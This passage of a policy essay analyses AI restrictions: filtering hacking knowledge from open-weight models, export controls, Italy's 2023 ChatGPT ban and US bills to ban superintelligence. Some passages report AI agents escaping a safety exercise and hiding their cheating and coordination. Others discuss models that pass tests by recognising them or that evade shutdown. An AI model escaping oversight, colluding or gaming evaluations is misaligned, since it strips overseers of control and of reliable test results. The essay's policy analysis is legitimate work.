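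Anthropic described its result as a 33% reduction because the score fell from 8.7 points above guessing to 5.8. Its unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a frontier model with much more.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the limit they set by filtering survived much more additional training than limits added to a finished model, but enough training can restore what a filter removed. Their filtered models could also use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore gives less protection when a model can find that information on the web.

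Several differences could explain why these filters seem to work better than Moonshot's. The biology experiments filtered the data from the beginning, while Moonshot built on K3, so its model probably kept what K3 already knew about hacking. Knowledge of a particular pathogen may appear in relatively few documents, whereas writing exploits requires the same understanding of code that any good programmer has. The models in all three biology experiments were also much smaller than K3.1 Pro, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science.

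### How long a gate on a closed model lasts

Open-weight models matter even to a developer that never publishes one, because they determine how long its own gates keep an ability from attackers. Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with what researchers measure:

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
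| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. The private ones may be the better guide because developers can train for tests whose questions are public. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, a gap that fits AISI's July range for hacking.

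CAISI found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out in June, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Uren (2026) was therefore too early in arguing that month that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot.

Once an equally capable open model appears, attackers may use it to do much of the harm that a closed model's classifier blocks, and the classifier may no longer justify the trouble it causes honest users. The developer should then loosen the limit on that ability and keep strict limits on newer abilities that open models don't have yet. Anthropic takes roughly this approach to flaws that other models can already find. But a slow attacker may never switch to the open model, so the developer should first check how much of the harm has moved there.

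The pace of open models also gives a rough estimate of the time Moonshot's removal gained. Without the removal, the score would have risen from 33.3% to 90.5% in about three months. At that average pace, 9.5 points take about two weeks. The true figure could be higher because gains may be slower near the top of the scale, but it would have to be several times higher to give defenders much extra time.

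### What export controls can do after publication

Export controls restrict who may receive something, so they are most useful while someone still holds the only copies. In January 2025 BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, imposed controls on the weights of advanced AI models. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule required a licence to send weights abroad if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it didn't cover open-weight models. The Trump administration later adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule (Mayer Brown, 2026). American export law also generally exempts software already public, though inno3's *Articulation of export control regulations (FR/EU/USA/CH)* describes how this exemption applies to AI as a grey area.

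Even a law without that exemption couldn't retrieve the copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". Computing power is a plausible chokepoint. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At one byte each, they need 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many users will therefore use a hosting company, which could check its customers and filter their requests. But a well-funded criminal group could buy its own machines, and hosts in other countries may not cooperate.

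Chip controls could also delay the next model. A commentary in Just Security argues that export controls can buy time but are unlikely to succeed when developers everywhere build on one another's published models. Another Just Security commentary argues that controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to identify their users, and would do little about domestic misuse.

Other suppliers can also fill a gap quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Washington's June order against Anthropic and advertised that companies anywhere could run it on their own hardware, according to Lawfare. Beijing, unlike Washington, can forbid a Chinese company to publish a model. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws, AsiaOne reported. The draft may not cover a general-purpose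 model that can do these things.

The US government has more authority over American developers, but its voluntary testing framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Tech Brew suggests that officials may see little point in reviewing safeguards that anyone can remove. But testers can also examine what a model can do without its safeguards, and after publication it is too late to act on the result. A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models a terrible idea but says they should meet the same risk requirements as closed ones. A mandatory rule would also have to survive in court. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only "a narrow path" for federal regulation. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, wants any licensing of weights to include free-speech protections, whether or not weights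 count as speech.

### A partial limit or no publication

Open weights have benefits that a hosted model can't fully match. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' data to anyone, adapt it to its own records and pay only for computing. No developer or government can switch off the hospital's copy, the way Fable 5 was switched off for its users in June. Researchers can study the model's inner workings, and AISI itself uses open weights for some safety research.

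Moonshot adds that open models help organisations inspect old software that nobody else reviews. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital takes longer to adapt.

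If Moonshot was going to publish K3.1 Pro anyway, removing some of its hacking ability was probably better than removing none. It is harder to judge whether the benefits of publishing outweigh the remaining danger. Suppose publishing a model brings $50 million of benefit a month and, without a filter, $80 million of harm. A filter that removes a tenth of the harm cuts the net loss from $30 million a month to $22 million, but not publishing would still be better. The filter would have to remove more than three-eighths of the harm to make publishing worthwhile.

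Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months. That lowers the added harm only if attackers could already get the same help from those models, and their developers had filters to prevent this. A weaker model published without such filters can therefore help attackers more than a stronger closed model does.

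Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so uncertainty is also a reason to wait. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and servers for 12 days before it published the weights. AISI's results came out about a month after publication, too late to affect the decision to publish.

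## Two outright bans: Italy's on ChatGPT and the one proposed on superintelligence

In spring 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, forced ChatGPT offline in the country for four weeks. In September 2026 two members of the US Congress proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most mental work. Economists have measured some of what Italians lost. The case for the American ban relies on argument, because nobody is known to have built a superintelligence. Critics think the bill would also cover AI that people already use.

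### Four weeks without ChatGPT

The Garante issued its emergency order on 30 March 2023. Ten days earlier, ChatGPT had leaked conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), a report by an Italian news agency. The order's legal grounds went beyond the leak to several suspected breaches of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. OpenAI hadn't properly told people what it did with their data, as Simmons & Simmons' *The Italian supervisory authority temporarily suspended ChatGPT* (2023) explains, and it had no clear legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. In a later decision, Garante Privacy (2024) also recalled that ChatGPT gave false information about real people and had no age check, though OpenAI meant it only for users over 13.

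Italy's order required OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It didn't mention banning ChatGPT, but ChatGPT can't answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked the whole country. As with the 2026 American order about foreign nationals, the company could comply with a narrow rule only by shutting off far more than the rule named.

In April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of demands by the end of the month. The demands covered the information OpenAI gave people, the rights of users and non-users, and the legal basis for using their data, according to Garante Privacy's press notice *ChatGPT*. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had published a fuller explanation of how it trained its models and given Europeans a form to refuse the use of their data. It said it couldn't reliably correct false statements about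 people, so it let them ask to have those statements deleted. Italian users had to confirm they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent.

A child could get past the age check with one click. The objection form was more useful, and it also helped people in countries that had never blocked ChatGPT. The four-week ban itself prevented little harm, because OpenAI had already trained the model on Italians' data. The Garante got results because OpenAI wanted to return and could meet the demands quickly. A ban can work as a bargaining tool, but a firm deadline backed by a fine might have brought the same changes without cutting anyone off. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company called disproportionate.

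### What programmers and investors lost

The ban came without warning and applied to only one country, so economists could use it as a natural experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in software releases in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days. For example, if Italian releases fell from ten to four while releases elsewhere fell from ten to nine, they would attribute five of the six lost releases to the ban.

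Italian programmers who belonged to an organisation were about 50% less likely to release a new version of their software in the first two business days of the ban, but their release rate then recovered. The ban had no systematic effect on their total GitHub activity, or on programmers without an organisation. The paper's summary describes the result as a fall in output of about half, which makes it sound broader than it was. Two days at half the usual rate amount to one day's lost releases in a four-week ban, and some programmers may only have postponed theirs.

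Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Google searches and at the use of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. They compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries that had resembled it before the ban. Interest in tools for getting around internet blocks rose significantly in Italy. The data don't show whether the programmers who recovered were using these tools, but if they were, that would explain why the disruption was so short.

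Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 GitHub users, measured the quality as well as the quantity of their work, and reached a different result. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Beginners may have been wasting time on the bad code that ChatGPT often wrote in 2023. If so, the loss from banning today's much better models would be larger. Because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout, as the paper notes, the study measured the effect of losing one product rather than all AI.

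Investors seem to have reacted much more strongly. Jeremy Bertomeu and three co-authors found that Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI had share returns about 9% lower than less exposed companies during the month-long ban. That gap is hard to reconcile with only two days of disruption on GitHub. Shareholders may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules to come, and other news that April may have affected the same companies.

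The programming results fit the earlier worry about displacement. A short ban on one product in one country does little damage when people have substitutes, and it prevents little harm for the same reason. The results are a poor guide to a global ban on building superintelligence. A tool that hides a user's location can't hide a data centre full of chips, and if every country forbade superintelligence, there would be no foreign system to use instead. The loss would also be harder to see, because Kreitmeir and Raschky could compare Italians with people who still had ChatGPT, while a global ban would leave no country with superintelligence for comparison.

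### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and published its text on 23 September. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the bill's two definitions of superintelligence: a system that outperforms people at most mental tasks or in most domains, and a system that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do so.

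The first definition had been broader three weeks earlier. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar included systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, an AI that only matched people at many tasks might have counted.

The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI. Stan reports that the bill's official summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twice that many by outside estimates. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. Developers would then need a charter, and they would have to submit their plans before building a system and get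 approval before releasing it. The staffing condition would make it easy for opponents of AI in Congress to prolong the pause by denying the department money to hire people.

Under the proposed superintelligence ban, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

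The most disputed part of the proposed superintelligence ban is its list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics.

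Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, argues that the proposed ban covers existing models. The first trait on the ban's list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list.

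A defender of the bill could reply that a model has the first trait only if it automates the whole research process, which would probably make most current models legal. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. But the phrase "greatly accelerate" doesn't require full automation. Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's assessment, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

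The criticism is therefore mostly right, and it matters more because, as Reason points out, people could be punished for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is very good at hacking. A hospital that runs it on its own machines might have to delete it or risk prosecution, even if it only uses the model to summarise notes. The sponsors also propose a pause, so they may want to stop the best current models too, in which case the bill's title describes only a small part of its effect.

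### Banning a process or a combination

In November Casar named a narrower priority for the next Congress: banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He wants the ban to last until people have better control of the technology. He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this might even win Republican votes. Representative Ro Khanna had announced a bill to temporarily ban recursive AI in September, as part of a larger package, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

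The proposed ban would leave people free to use any existing model for medicine, law or ordinary programming. It targets recursive self-improvement, which could make AI improve too fast for anyone to check. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill, but Reason found that its text mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

The definition is hard because AI can take over research gradually. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, one task after another. Research then speeds up as follows:

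| Share of research time that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit from human work |

A ban on full automation would permit the third row, where research with a small human role could still run up to a hundred times faster. In practice, chips and experiments would slow it down, but the law wouldn't. A ban that began at 20% would stop much of the work that AI companies do today. Casar would have to choose a share, and inspectors would have to measure it inside each company.

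Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, would restrict systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argued that the danger lies in combining all three, and that a system with only one or two of these traits can still be a tool that people control.

| Example | Intelligence | Generality | Autonomy |
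|---|---|---|---|
| Program that predicts the shapes of proteins | High | Low | Low |
| Driverless car | Moderate | Low | High |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | High | High | Low |
| Agent that runs research projects by itself | High | High | High |

Only the last would face his strictest rules. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a more recent version of the proposal. Under it, developers could keep building narrow tools, as well as systems far less capable than the best ones in programming, hacking and autonomy. To go further, a developer would have to show an independent authority "with high assurance" that people could keep the system under control.

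Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, prefers this to the Sanders bill because companies would have a standard to aim for. Under a permanent ban, only another act of Congress could allow superintelligence, however safe it had become. An open letter from 2025, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted in an earlier bill on data centres, asked for a prohibition only until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

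The weak point of Aguirre's proposal is autonomy, because it is easy to add. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent with a short program that feeds its answers back to it and lets it use other software. If a regulator approved the third system in the table, users might turn it into the fourth. The proposal works better if the regulator judges a model by what it could do with such additions, but many current chatbots would then fall into the restricted class.

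### The case for a rule without exceptions

The best reason for a flat ban is that some harms can't be reversed. A regulator who allows a bad hiring tool can withdraw it and compensate the applicants. If a system takes control from people or kills most of them, no regulator will be left to correct the mistake. In the example with uses A, B and C, the ban did better than the gate when C's harm was severe enough, provided that not too much use got past the ban.

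Narrow rules also depend on tests, and a capable system may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose one new system in ten is dangerous, and 95% of safe systems pass the test. If the test catches 70% of the dangerous systems, a system that passes still has a 3.4% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous systems always recognise the test and pass, the chance is 10.5%, slightly above the original 10% because a few safe systems failed.

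The July attack on Hugging Face gives this worry a factual basis. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from what was meant to be a safety exercise and tried to hide their cheating and coordination, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. These agents were far from superintelligent, and people eventually caught them, but a much more capable system might leave less evidence.

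Rules with exceptions also tend to loosen. Each applicant can argue that its own request is unusually safe, or that a rival already has permission. If officials wrongly approve one dangerous request in twenty, there is a 40% chance that they will approve at least one out of ten. Rules without exceptions can erode too, as happened when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But people are more likely to notice the repeal of a ban than the tenth exception to a complicated rule.

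### "No gas" and "some gas"

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gave another reason to prefer simple limits. He examined how enemies limit a war when they can't negotiate or trust each other's promises. Germany, Britain and the United States all had poison gas in the Second World War but didn't use it against one another on the battlefield. A 1925 treaty banned its use, but no court could have enforced it and the United States hadn't ratified it. Schelling thought the restraint was largely a tacit agreement.

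An agreement to use only some gas would have been much harder to reach without talking. One side might think it fair to use gas only against soldiers, the other only in defence or after a warning, and neither would know which limit the other had in mind. A shell that landed in the wrong place could also look like a deliberate breach. Schelling observed that "no gas" was simple and unambiguous. Because there was only one version of it, each side could guess that the other would settle on it too, and both would know at once if someone broke it.

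The same reasoning applies to two governments that each fear the other's AI. If Washington allowed very capable systems for defensive research under strict supervision, Beijing couldn't easily tell whether a project qualified. It might assume the project didn't and start its own. Banning both sides from building such systems would leave less room for interpretation.

The comparison has limits, though. Soldiers know within minutes that an enemy has used gas, and their side can retaliate in kind, but a government could train a forbidden system in secret, and its rival might find out only too late to respond. Gas also promised no quick victory, whereas President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. A country that believes this has a much stronger reason to cheat.

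Superintelligence is also a less natural category than gas. People would disagree about whether a system beats humans in most domains, so the bill's main definition is closer to "some gas". Its limit of 10^25 operations is precise, but a rival would have no particular reason to settle on that number without discussion. "No training run larger than the largest so far" might be easier to agree on, because Schelling noticed that people often settle on the status quo, which stands out. Even then, both sides would need to know how large that run was, and developers could still build better AI with the same computing power.

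### What a ban gives up, and who would obey it

A ban has to prevent enough harm to make up for the medicines, inventions and years of life that people would otherwise have had. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would save a tenth of them, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. The world has about eight billion people, so a year's delay would have to lower the risk of human extinction by at least 0.075 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. If future generations count too, a much smaller reduction is enough.

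The saving of a tenth is only a guess, and part of it may not require superintelligence. Casar said his bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. A program that can only design drugs might deliver many of them. A ban on general systems gives up less if narrow ones can achieve more. But if today's leading models are the best tools for medical research, a pause at 10^25 operations would set that research back substantially from the first year.

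Other countries may not follow an American ban. Marcus supports a temporary pause in principle but calls a permanent, unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to an American pause without an international agreement. If a foreign company builds the system anyway, Americans bear the same risk of catastrophe and have less influence over how the system is developed. By contrast, a country can partly protect itself from ordinary misuse by policing its own users.

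The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Pinsent Masons reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in the UK and elsewhere on similar bans. Countries that passed such a law would still need to check on one another and on countries without one.

Inspectors would find the largest training runs much more easily than an Italian user who hides their location, because those runs need huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But a given ability takes less computing as methods improve, and an inspector who counts chips can't see whether a company uses them to train a forbidden system or to serve millions of customers. Clark's (2026) summary of a RAND study in *Import AI 473* lists technology to verify possible agreements among the things the United States should fund now. Until such technology exists,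 governments would have to trust each other to some extent, and an outright ban needs less trust than a detailed rule only if they can detect a breach.

### A ban on one class of AI is a granular rule

Whether a rule is binary depends on how much it covers. The superintelligence bill gives a developer of one forbidden system no options, so it is binary for that system. For AI as a whole, it is granular, because it forbids one class and leaves film recommendations, driverless cars and most medical software alone. All three proposals divide AI in this way:

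| Proposal | What it forbids | What officials must measure | How the restriction could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, and systems with any precursor trait | Ability compared with humans, six traits, training computing | A new law, though the pause on advanced AI ends sooner |
| Casar's narrower aim | AI that builds better AI | How far AI has taken over research | Better control of the technology |
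| Aguirre | Systems that combine all three traits, until proved safe | Intelligence, generality, autonomy | Proof of control that satisfies an independent authority |

Supporters of a ban therefore still have to rely on measurement, though avoiding it was one of their reasons for wanting a ban. An official who has to decide whether a chatbot deceives humans needs a test for deception, and the system may recognise that test as easily as any other. Supporters can reduce the problem by setting the threshold well below the point of danger, so that a mistaken measurement rarely lets a catastrophic system through. The limit of 10^25 operations does this without requiring any judgement about a system's behaviour, but it also stops many harmless systems.

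The line would also miss some serious dangers, such as the drug-discovery program MegaSyn or a small model that a developer trains for hacking. The precursor traits may cover such programs, but only if officials test systems one ability at a time. Under Sanders and Casar's summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading a shutdown command. If a developer could then release the altered system, the agency would be deciding what a model may do as well as whether it may exist.
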